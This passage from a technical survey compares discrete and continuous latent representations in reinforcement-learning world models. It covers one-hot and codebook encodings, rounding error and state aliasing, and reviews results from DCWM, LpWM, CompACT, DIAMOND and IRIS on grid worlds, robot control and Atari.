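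Because the worlds are partly random, a prediction can differ from what happened and still be correct. Meyer and colleagues therefore ran the same policy for 30 steps in each world and in the learned model, repeated this 10,000 times, and compared how often each state occurred. In the empty world, the one-hot code and the dense continuous code both gave near-perfect models. The task was so easy that they did not test the sparse continuous code there. The one-hot code was more accurate in the crossing world, and its advantage was larger in the door-key world. In the continuous models, the agent rarely got through the gap in the wall, and these models had trouble predicting that it would pick up the key. Both events are rare in random walks.

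The discrete codes' advantage depended on the size of the predictor. When Meyer and colleagues added more units to each layer, the differences between the codes disappeared. With fewer units, the continuous models got worse faster. A small network could therefore model more of the world with a discrete code, but a larger network could learn the same dynamics from any of the codes.

In their most informative experiment, Meyer and colleagues changed how a VQ-VAE's codes were represented while keeping the information constant. When the VQ-VAE chooses entry 5 of its codebook, the predictor can receive either a one-hot vector with the fifth bit on or the 64 real numbers stored in that entry. Both forms are discrete and identify the same entry, and the experiment gave them the same dimensions. The model using one-hot vectors was far more accurate, so neither discreteness alone nor a difference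 in what the encoder records can explain the advantage.

One-hot vectors are both binary and sparse, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate these properties. An advantage that comes from sparsity might not extend to Boolean codes in general. DWMR's codes, for example, are binary but not sparse, because its penalties favour bits that are on about half the time.

Tests of policy learning suggest that sparsity does matter. In these tests, the agent had no world model and learned directly which action to take for each code. At first the VQ-VAE did worst of the three autoencoders, because it learned to reconstruct images most slowly. Meyer and colleagues then delayed policy learning until all three autoencoders were about equally good. With this change, the one-hot code and the sparse continuous code needed a third to a half as many updates as the dense one.

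Finally, they rearranged the walls and objects at regular intervals, so the agent had to keep adapting. The table gives the average reward collected per layout, with 95% confidence intervals over 30 runs. In the end-to-end version, the encoder learned only from reward, not from reconstructing images.

| Code | Crossing | Door key |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Dense continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
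| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| One-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

Switching from dense to sparse real-valued codes accounts for much of the gain in the crossing world and a smaller part of it in the door-key world. The VQ-VAE's reconstruction error also rose less after each change, so its encoder generalised better to new layouts. However, all three worlds consist of discrete cells and objects, which may favour a discrete code.

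### One joint angle in three encodings

Robots pose a different problem, because their joint angles and speeds vary continuously and have a natural order. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) presents a discrete code that keeps this order. The world model is called DCWM, and the agent that plans with it is called DC-MPC. The agent observes measurements from simulated robots, not images.

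DCWM rounds each number x from the encoder to one of L levels. For an odd L, with m = (L − 1)/2, the result is

c = round(m · tanh(x)) / m

With five levels, m = 2 and c can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, if x = 0.4, then tanh(x) ≈ 0.38. Multiplying by m gives 0.76, which rounds to 1, and dividing by m gives c = 0.5. DCWM pairs a five-level number with a three-level number, which gives a codebook of 15 entries. A latent state normally consists of 512 such pairs. The entries are fixed, so training determines only which ones the encoder selects. The straight-through estimator lets gradients pass through the rounding step.

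Suppose that one number records the angle of a knee, rounded to the nearest 30 degrees. The angle could be written in three ways:

| Knee angle | One-hot | Label | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| 30° | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | −0.5 |
| 60° | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 90° | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.5 |
| 120° | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1 |

The one-hot form discards the order of the angles. The vector for 30° is √2 away from the vectors for both 60° and 120°, so a network has to learn from data that 30° and 60° are similar. Labels and codebook values both keep the order, and for a single angle they differ only in scale.

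Labels fail when the code records two quantities. Suppose that the three-level number records whether the knee is straightening (−1), still (0) or bending (1). There are now 15 combinations, which we can number from 1 to 15 by going through the three movements at 0°, then the three at 30°, and so on:

| State of the knee | Label | Codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 30°, bending | 6 | (−0.5, 1) |
| 60°, straightening | 7 | (0, −1) |
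| 60°, bending | 9 | (0, 1) |

According to the labels, a knee bending at 30° is closer to one straightening at 60° than to one bending at 60°. The codebook correctly places it closer to the knee bending at 60°, at a distance of about 0.5, than to the one straightening at 60°, at about 2.06. In DCWM itself, training determines what the two numbers represent, and nobody assigns them to angle and movement beforehand.

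Binary codes can also preserve the order of values. If four bits stand for "at least 30°", "at least 60°", "at least 90°" and "at least 120°", then 30° becomes 1000, 60° becomes 1100 and 120° becomes 1111. The Hamming distance is 1 between the codes for 30° and 60°, and 3 between those for 30° and 120°. Scannell and colleagues did not test this type of encoding.

They tested the other three by changing the input to the networks that estimate reward, estimate long-term value and choose actions. In Humanoid Walk, where the agent learns to make a simulated human body walk, it learned fastest with the codebook form and had difficulty with the label form. In the other tasks, the agent needed no more experience with one-hot vectors than with codebook vectors, but one-hot vectors took longer to process because 512 variables with 15 values each require 7,680 inputs instead of 1,024. The predictor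 kept the codebook form throughout, because the agent failed to learn when the predictor used one of the other forms.

Meyer and colleagues found that one-hot vectors worked better than codebook vectors, and Scannell and colleagues found the reverse. One likely reason is that joint angles have a natural order, while walls, keys and doors do not. DCWM's fixed levels are also ordered, unlike the VQ-VAE's learned entries. In addition, DCWM uses codebook vectors only as inputs. Its predictor outputs a probability for each of the 15 entries, much like the successful one-hot model in the grid worlds. The unsuccessful model there had to output the 64 real numbers directly.

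### Two equally likely outcomes

The form of the output matters most when one state and action can lead to different results. Suppose that a robot steps on the edge of a kerb. Half the time the foot holds and the knee ends up straight, at 0°, and half the time the foot slips and the knee ends up at 120°. In the codebook form these outcomes are −1 and 1. If the predictor outputs a single number y and its loss is the squared error, the average loss is

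½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1

The best output is y = 0, which stands for 60°, an angle that never occurs after this step. Rounding doesn't help because 0 is a valid level, so the rollout continues from a state that is wrong in both cases.

A classifier instead outputs a probability for each of the five angles. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the angle that occurred. Here the loss is −½ log q(0°) − ½ log q(120°), which is lowest when both probabilities are ½ and the other three are 0. A sample from this distribution is always 0° or 120°, the two angles that actually occur.

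The problem comes from averaging the codes, not from squared error itself. If the targets are one-hot vectors, the output that minimizes squared error is their average, (½, 0, 0, 0, ½), which contains the same probabilities as the classifier's output. This may be why Meyer and colleagues saw little change in accuracy when they trained their one-hot model with squared error.

Continuous models can also represent two outcomes if they predict a distribution. A single Gaussian would be centred on 60° with a wide spread, but a mixture of Gaussians can have a peak at each angle. Dreamer 4 can produce either outcome while training with a squared error, because it generates each prediction from random noise. Its network learns to recover the true next state from a blend of that state and noise. Suppose the true state is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and an equal blend of state and noise (with a standard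 deviation of 1) has the value 0.4. This value is about five times as likely to have come from 1 as from −1, so the output that minimises the expected squared error is about 0.66. Further steps with less noise move the result to 1, whereas some other starting noise would have led to −1.

A classifier can still go wrong when an outcome involves several variables. DreamerV2 and DCWM predict each variable separately, given the current state, so they can combine parts of different outcomes. WAE-MDP avoids this by predicting each bit from the ones before it.

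DCWM also merges the two outcomes when it plans. In training, it samples each next code from the predicted probabilities, but in planning it averages the possible codes, weighted by those probabilities. For the kerb, this gives ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0, or 60° again. Scannell and colleagues chose the average because sampling made the evaluation of plans too noisy, and they suggest it works because an average of ordered levels falls sensibly between them. Because of this averaging, the planner's states after the first predicted step are usually not codebook entries, so DC-MPC couldn't use them for exact duplicate detection. Any benefit it gets from a discrete code comes mainly through training.

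### What helped DCWM

Scannell and colleagues tested changes to the world model one at a time on 20 tasks. With squared error as the loss, a continuous latent learned more slowly than a discrete one. The full model, which combined a discrete latent with cross-entropy loss and random draws during training, learned fastest. A version with cross-entropy but no random draws did not match it, so the researchers credit much of the additional gain to the draws.

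The ability to represent several outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Scannell and colleagues also had the continuous model predict a Gaussian and then a mixture of three Gaussians. These versions sometimes learned locomotion tasks faster but did far worse than the plain continuous model on robot-arm tasks. The full model's random predictions also helped in deterministic environments, possibly because rounding gives the same code to slightly different states, which can then develop differently.

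The main baselines for DC-MPC were TD-MPC2, which has a continuous latent, and DreamerV3. DC-MPC and TD-MPC2 plan in much the same way. They simulate several hundred short action sequences, refine the best ones, carry out the first action and plan again.

| Task family | Tasks | DC-MPC against TD-MPC2 | DC-MPC against DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (balancing, reaching, locomotion) | 30 | better overall, owing to the dog and humanoid tasks | better |
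| Meta-World (robot arm) | 45 | about equal | much better |
| MyoSuite (muscle-driven hand) | 5 | about equal | better |

The dog and humanoid bodies are the most complex in the set, and the dog has 223 measurements and 38 controls. Scannell and colleagues suggest that a discrete code simplifies the dynamics most in such cases. But the agents differ in other ways too, and Scannell and colleagues adjusted DC-MPC's exploration and some other settings for particular tasks.

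Putting DCWM's latent state inside TD-MPC2 is a fairer test. This swap improved results somewhat on ten DeepMind Control tasks and made no clear difference on ten Meta-World tasks. The comparison still wasn't perfectly matched, because the swap also changed the weights of the loss terms.

The type of discrete code explains little of DC-MPC's large lead over DreamerV3. When Scannell and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's one-hot code with DCWM's codebook, DreamerV3 still failed to learn Dog Run and Humanoid Walk. They suspect that its decoder is the cause, because adding a decoder to DC-MPC also harmed learning in these tasks.

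Later work by some of the same researchers gives reason to doubt the value of rounding. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recordings from several related tasks and tested them on new ones, such as running at a different speed. They tested combinations of three kinds of latent state and different losses. The table averages their published scores over nine control tasks, with six runs per task. "Bounded" refers to the normalisation that TD-MPC2 applies to its continuous latents, and the cosine loss compares only the directions of two vectors.

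| Latent state | Squared error | Cosine | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 803 | 812 | not tested |
| Bounded continuous | 784 | 770 | not tested |
| Discrete | 775 | 771 | 826 |

Discrete latents did no better than ordinary continuous ones trained with the same loss. They did better only when trained with cross-entropy, and Nakhaei and colleagues conclude that this loss, not discretisation, is the main source of the gain. But this kind of cross-entropy needs a finite set of outcomes to classify, so the loss requires a discrete code. The gain was also small, less than 2% over the best continuous version. These agents used the world model only to learn a good latent state and did not plan with it, which may be why rounding alone helped in the DCWM experiments but not here.

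### Better scores without readable codes

The experiments on these agents measure reward, prediction error and learning speed, so they don't show whether people can read the codes. Nobody has established what the values of DreamerV2's 32 variables or DCWM's 512 stand for. A better score is not evidence that a model is easier to inspect, because a network can use a code that people can't interpret.

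Nakhaei and colleagues measured how closely single coordinates follow single physical factors, such as limb length or target speed. They applied the measure only to a continuous vector that encodes which task the agent faces, not to the discrete states. The same measure could compare discrete and continuous latent states if the simulator supplies the true factors.

### Random ghosts in a small Pac-Man

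DeepCubeAI's matched drift test compared rounded and unrounded rollouts in deterministic puzzles, whereas Parisot and colleagues designed their Pac-Man-like game to include randomness. Three ghosts move at random on an eight-by-eight board, while walls, pellets and the player follow fixed rules. Because the researchers know all the rules, they can check whether each predicted move is legal even when it differs from what happened in the real game.

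The categorical models divide the board into 16 patches of two by two cells. Each cell has seven possible contents, so a patch has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible values, which a fixed table numbers individually. The continuous models receive the same patches as colours and generate new ones from noise, much as Dreamer 4 does. Each type comes in two versions, one that predicts the patches in order and one that refines the whole board over several passes. The four models are similar in size and trained on the same data.

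After every step, the program also replaces each pixel from a continuous model with the nearest legal colour. Both types of model therefore continue from an exact board, so rounding away small errors can't explain the difference between them.

All four models predicted the walls, pellets and player almost perfectly one step ahead. They differed mainly on the ghosts, which sometimes vanished in the continuous models. The best categorical model predicted the patches in order and always chose the most likely value. After a fifth of the full training budget, about 86% of its 64-step rollouts contained no illegal move. The continuous models did worse even though they can represent several outcomes, so learning to represent them was harder in practice.

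A legal rollout can still misrepresent the risks. If a ghost is equally likely to go left or right, a model that always predicts the same direction never breaks a rule, but an agent that plans with it will treat the other corridor as safe. Parisot and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities of ghost positions with the true ones, using total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For this test, the categorical models sampled values instead of taking the most likely one.

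| Model after full training | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Categorical, patches in order | 0.30 |
| Continuous, patches in order | 0.33 |
| Continuous, whole board | 0.34 |
| Categorical, whole board | 0.67 |

The best and worst models are both categorical. The worst one first fixes the patches it predicts with the most confidence, which may favour common outcomes too strongly. So how a model combines its separate predictions can matter more than whether they are discrete.

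In a second environment, a 3D maze, categorical models again did better with little training, but continuous ones closed much of the gap as training continued. Similarly, Meyer and colleagues found that the discrete code's advantage shrank with larger predictors. Parisot and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on driving videos, by Mousakhan and colleagues, in which continuous models did better, but caution that the discrete codes also lost visual detail, so the result may not reflect how well each type learned the dynamics.

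## What a discrete code throws away

The 8-puzzle has a finite number of positions, so a long enough bit code can represent every one exactly. A robot hand's position varies continuously, so any finite code has to round it.

### Rounding a coordinate

Suppose that a coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and that a code gives it k bits. Uniform rounding divides the range into 2^k equal cells and replaces each value with the middle of its cell. A cell is 2^−k wide, so

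error ≤ 2^−(k+1)

Three bits give eight cells and a maximum error of 0.0625. Each extra bit halves the maximum, so ten bits bring it below 0.0005.

A small rounding error can hide an important difference. Suppose a pusher moves along a line towards a block whose near face is at 0.72, and the code uses three bits for each one's position. One push moves the pusher 0.06 to the right.

| Pusher starts at | Code before (pusher, block) | Pusher ends at | Block's face ends at | Code after |
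|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 101, 101 | 0.70 | 0.72 (no contact) | 101, 101 |
| 0.70 | 101, 101 | 0.76 | 0.76 (contact) | 110, 110 |

The code and the action are the same in both rows, so a predictor that receives nothing else must give the same output for both. If the two starts are equally common, the best it can do is give each outcome a probability of ½. This problem is called state aliasing. A larger predictor or more training data can't solve it, because the code doesn't contain the difference between the two starts.

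The pusher touches the block if it starts beyond 0.66, so only the cell that contains 0.66 is ambiguous. That cell covers 12.5% of the range with three bits and 0.4% with eight. A learned encoder could also remove this ambiguity by putting a cell boundary at exactly 0.66, but a push of 0.03 makes contact only from 0.69, so the best boundary depends on the action. Memory can also help, because several past codes and actions together may narrow down the pusher's position.

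### LpWM: an on/off pattern with magnitudes

In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) study latent states that combine an on/off pattern with real numbers. Each state is a vector of non-negative numbers, many of them exactly 0. In (0, 1.3, 0, 0.4), for example, the second and fourth units are active. The pattern of active units, called the support, is the bit vector 0101, and the magnitudes are 1.3 and 0.4.

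LpWM is a modified LeWM, whose Gaussian penalty produces dense vectors, meaning that almost none of their numbers are 0. LpWM's loss is

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖ + λR

where ẑ′ is the predicted latent state, z′ is the encoding of the next image, and R is a penalty that prevents collapse and encourages zeros. The program computes R in four steps:

1. Draw random target vectors, taking each number from a distribution centred on 0 and replacing negative values with 0.
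2. Choose a random direction and project the latent vectors and the target vectors onto it, which gives two lists of numbers.
3. Sort both lists and measure how far apart the numbers of equal rank are.
4. Repeat this for many directions and average the results.

If every image had the same latent vector, the list would contain one repeated number and could not match the spread of the target list. A final layer sets negative outputs to 0, and its backward pass uses the gradient of a smoother function so that inactive units can keep learning. About half the numbers in the target vectors are 0. In the trained models, between 28% and 63% of units were active, so these codes are much less sparse than DreamerV2's, in which 3% of the bits are on.

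### Linear dynamics from a table of cells

Kuang and colleagues motivate sparse codes with an extreme case in which only one unit is active. Divide the state space into N cells, each with a representative point no more than ε from any state in the cell, and encode a state as the one-hot vector of its cell. For each action a, find the cell to which the action takes each representative point. These results form a matrix P(a) with a single 1 in every column, and the latent dynamics are

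z′ = P(a)z

This is exactly linear in z, however complicated the original dynamics are. But the matrix is a lookup table with a column for every cell, so its linearity doesn't make the dynamics easier to read.

The theorem assumes that the state space is bounded and closed, that the environment is deterministic, and that the dynamics are Lipschitz. The last condition means that there is a constant L such that no action can make two states more than L times as far apart as they were. The error after one step is then at most (L + 1)ε. Rounding the current state causes an error of up to ε, which the action can stretch to Lε, and rounding the next state adds up to ε. After H steps the limit is

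ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^H)

For ten steps, this is 11ε if L = 1 and 2,047ε if L = 2. The number of cells also grows quickly. With four coordinates between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 requires 100 intervals per coordinate, or 100 million cells in total.

The pushing example meets the Lipschitz condition because the block moves only as far as the pusher travels after touching it. Smaller cells can therefore make the error in the block's position as small as needed. If the block fell off a table at the first touch, two almost identical starting states could lead to very different outcomes, and no finite L would satisfy the condition.

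A one-hot vector is a string of bits, so the theorem shows that a large enough Boolean code can be accurate under these assumptions. The theorem doesn't apply to LpWM's codes, which have many active units.

### Sparse codes and small predictors

Kuang and colleagues tested those codes by training LpWM and LeWM with predictors of different sizes. In the main task, PushT, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner, like DC-MPC's, simulates several hundred action sequences and refines the best ones. Here, the best sequences are those whose predicted final state is closest to the latent state of the goal image.

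The table gives the difference in success rate between LpWM and LeWM. The ranges cover latent vectors of different lengths, and the parameter counts are for the shortest vectors, which have 384 numbers.

| Predictor | Parameters | Advantage of sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one past state | 0.30 million | none (both fail) |
| Linear, three past states | 0.59 million | 11–23 points |
| Linear with an added nonlinear layer | 0.74 million | 24–57 points |
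| The same, with matrices that depend on the state | 0.81 million | 36–45 points |
| One-layer transformer | 5.6 million | little or none |
| Six-layer transformer | 25.8 million | little or none |

The sparse code helped most when the predictor was strong enough for the task but not so strong that it could learn the dynamics from either code. In an easier task, moving a dot through a doorway, a single linear layer succeeded nearly 100% of the time with both codes.

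The comparison between sparse and dense codes has some weaknesses. The "linear" predictors for sparse codes set negative outputs to 0, so only the predictors for dense codes are strictly linear. Each configuration had only one training run. Both kinds of code consist of real numbers, so the results are evidence for sparsity but don't show whether binary codes help.

### Zones in the pattern, position in the magnitudes

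To find out what the support records, Kuang and colleagues used a room divided into four or nine zones. Each zone adds its own constant push to the movement of a dot:

new position = old position + movement chosen by the agent + push of the current zone

A linear probe on the support alone identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, matching a probe on the full vector. The dot's position was easier to predict from the magnitudes than from the support. Two places in the same zone had similar supports, and the similarity dropped sharply at the boundary. This happened even in a version of the room with no visible zones, so the encoder must have learned the zones from how the dot moves.

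The split between zones and positions did not carry over directly to a robot arm moving a cube. Changes in the on/off pattern mostly followed the arm's movement (correlation 0.87) and were almost uncorrelated with contact between the gripper and the cube (0.05). Adding a penalty for changes in the pattern between consecutive images raised the correlation with contact to 0.61 without affecting planning success. The pattern therefore doesn't automatically match the events a person would consider important.

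Without LpWM's magnitudes, the remaining bits would still show which push applies, but they would locate the dot less precisely, so a planner would have trouble predicting when the dot will cross into another zone. Kuang and colleagues did not test planning with these bits alone or train a purely Boolean version.

A Boolean model could store the position in additional bits. The room is 224 pixels wide, so eight bits per coordinate are enough to record the position to within half a pixel. But in ordinary binary, moving from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits (01111111 to 10000000), which conflicts with the aim of having small changes in the world flip few bits. An "at least" code like the one for the knee angle avoids this, but it needs 223 bits per coordinate.

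### Eight tokens per image

*Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents CompACT, which encodes a photograph as 8 or 16 tokens for a planner to use. Each token consists of six numbers rounded to fixed levels, much like DCWM's codes, and has 64,000 possible values, so eight tokens hold about 128 bits.

In their theoretical argument, a code is sufficient for planning if it contains as much information about the best action, a*, as the image does. If every image has exactly one best action, the smallest sufficient code needs H(a*) bits, the entropy of the best action. This is because a code can't convey more information than its own entropy, and a code that specifies only the best action has an entropy of exactly H(a*).

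The 8-puzzle has at most four moves, so two bits would be sufficient in this sense. But an encoder that outputs "up" has already solved the planning problem. The code "up" doesn't identify the current position, so a predictor can't use it to work out the next one. The best move also depends on the goal, which a general encoder doesn't receive. A code for search has to distinguish all the reachable positions, which takes 18 bits. The theorem therefore gives a lower limit for representing the best move, and experiments are needed to test whether 128 bits are enough for predicting and comparing future states.

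Kim and colleagues tested this on recordings of robots driving. The planner receives a current image and a goal image and must find the path between them. The table gives the error between planned and recorded paths for two datasets, RECON and SCAND. SD-VAE is a continuous encoder, and FlexTok is another discrete one.

| Encoder | Tokens per image | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND | Seconds per plan |
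|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 784 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 178.8 |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 16.7 |
| FlexTok | 16 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 14.5 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 5.8 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 4.8 |

Planning with eight tokens was 37 times faster than with SD-VAE, but the error was 9% higher on RECON and 31% higher on SCAND, so "comparable" fits only the RECON result. Having fewer tokens explains only part of the speedup, because the continuous model also generates each prediction by removing noise over many steps. The task was also fairly simple. According to the supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens*, the planner looks two seconds ahead and considers only straight paths with a turn at the end.

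CompACT doesn't preserve fine textures, lighting or shadows. Its decoder uses the 8 or 16 tokens as a guide and fills in plausible details. The images look sharp, but a viewer can't tell which details came from the code and which the decoder added. This weakens the usual check of decoding a plan into images, since a convincing image may show an object or surface incorrectly.

A small codebook is also too coarse for motor commands. *Hydra* (Nazeri, Card and colleagues, 2026) therefore plans a robot's route with discrete codes and executes it with continuous commands. Its action codebook has only 64 entries, each standing for a general movement such as a sweeping left turn. After the search chooses a sequence of entries, another network generates the exact speeds and turning rates. The search also uses the rounding error, which is the distance between a predicted visual state and the nearest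 codebook entry. If that distance is large, the planner treats the state as unfamiliar and penalizes the route. This can't detect a hazard that the encoder places close to a familiar entry.

### Lost details in Atari games

Although textures may not matter for driving two seconds ahead, a few pixels can decide an Atari game. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) argue that discrete latents can lose such details, including a distant traffic light or pedestrian in real-world settings. Their agent, DIAMOND, predicts images without a latent code. It starts from noise and generates the next frame directly as pixels, guided by the last four frames and actions.

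The DIAMOND paper compares rollouts from its world model and IRIS, both trained on the same 100,000 frames per game. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and then into a reward again. The bricks and score changed inconsistently in Breakout, as did the small dots that the player has to collect in Road Runner. DIAMOND's rollouts had none of these errors. Mistaking an enemy for a reward harms an agent that learns inside the model, but these are selected examples and don't show how often such errors occur.

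The scores come from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets about two hours of play per game. IRIS, DreamerV3 and STORM all use discrete codes. In the last row, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches a human player.

| Game | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
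| Battle Zone | 13,074 | 12,250 | 13,540 | 4,702 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 649 | 641 | 20 |
| Mean over 26 games | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.46 |

DIAMOND had the best mean, and it did well in the three games where Alonso and colleagues had found that details mattered. But its lead almost disappears in the interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On that measure, DIAMOND scored 0.641 and STORM scored 0.636.

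These agents differ in much more than whether their states are discrete. DIAMOND's world model generates images by removing noise, while IRIS predicts tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND has 13 million parameters and IRIS has 30 million, so size probably doesn't explain DIAMOND's advantage, but their architectures and losses also differ. During play, IRIS passes real frames through its encoder and decoder, so its policy never receives the details lost in encoding, while DIAMOND's policy receives the original frames. Because DIAMOND's predictor doesn't compress images, the comparison can't show whether a continuous latent of similar size would have kept those details.

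Scores in single games are also noisy. When Alonso and colleagues reduced the noise-removal steps from three to one, the score in Asterix rose from 3,699 to 6,687, although the average over ten games fell by about a third. The one-step result comes from a single run.

### What later agents scored

Later results have not settled which form works better. *Simulus* (2025), which uses discrete tokens, reached a mean of 1.65 on the same benchmark. It beat DIAMOND in Breakout (149 to 133) and Bank Heist (347 to 20) but scored only 1,369 in Asterix. The agent in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), which also uses discrete latents, reached 1.62.

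*EDELINE* (2025) generates images from noise, as DIAMOND does, but adds a longer memory. Its mean score was 1.87, with large gains in Bank Heist and Hero, two games that depend on memory. DIAMOND therefore probably did poorly in Bank Heist because of its four-frame memory, not its continuous images. A more direct way to compare world models is to freeze each one after training and train a new policy inside it, as in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

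### Three causes of lost information

When a discrete model misses something important, the code may have too few values, training through the rounding step may have gone badly, or the loss may have rewarded the wrong details. These problems can produce the same scores but need different fixes.

Having too few codes causes aliasing like that in the pushing example, and the remedy is to add bits. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), the paper that introduced IRIS, tested this by increasing the number of tokens per frame from 16 to 64, or from 144 bits to 576. The score rose from 854 to 1,890 in Asterix and from 53 to 283 in Bank Heist. In Alien, the 16-token version often left the player out of the picture. The 64-token version drew the player correctly, but the score rose only from 420 to 570, so the lost detail was not the main obstacle there. Parisot and colleagues used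 a categorical code with a separate value for every possible patch of the board in their Pac-Man-like game, so it lost nothing.

Poor training can leave a large codebook mostly unused. CompACT's encoder is built on DINOv3, a pretrained image network. When Kim and colleagues kept the pretrained scale and shift values in its last layer, training collapsed onto a small part of the codebook. Resetting those values solved the problem without adding any codes. A researcher can check for this failure by counting the codes in use and by training the same encoder with the same loss but no rounding. If the unrounded version keeps the missing detail and many codes are unused, poor training is the likely cause.

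A badly chosen loss can discard important details even when there are enough codes and training works as intended. An enemy of four by four pixels covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 frame, so a loss that averages the error over all pixels gives it very little weight. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of the loss more directly by comparing a frozen DINOv3 with one that they continued to train for reconstruction, using 16 tokens in both cases. The path error on RECON was 1.33 with the frozen network and 1.47 with the retrained one. They argue that the error was higher because training for reconstruction shifted the features towards visual detail and away from the layout of the scene. Continuous codes can also lose important details. LeWM's latent distances carried almost no information about the ball that the agent had to move.

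The causes can also combine. DIAMOND's loss gives a small enemy as little weight as any other pixel-based loss does, but the model has no compressed code, so it doesn't have to drop the enemy to keep the background.

The number of bits a code needs also depends on what else the decoder receives. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2024) gave the encoder and decoder the past frames and actions, so the code had to record only changes that could not be predicted from them. On the hardest 1% of test frames from Crafter, their 40-bit code reproduced the images with only minor errors, while IRIS failed with 160 bits. When they replaced the predicted codes with random ones, the landscape and the player's movements stayed correct, but cows appeared and disappeared.

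This saving would be a disadvantage for graph search. The same 40 bits can describe a cow appearing in many different landscapes, so two equal codes don't mean the environment is in the same state. A search program would also have to compare the history or the decoded image. Micheli and colleagues gave the predictor a continuous summary of each frame in addition to the code. Without this summary, the agent's return after 10 million frames fell from 16.1 to 12.6.
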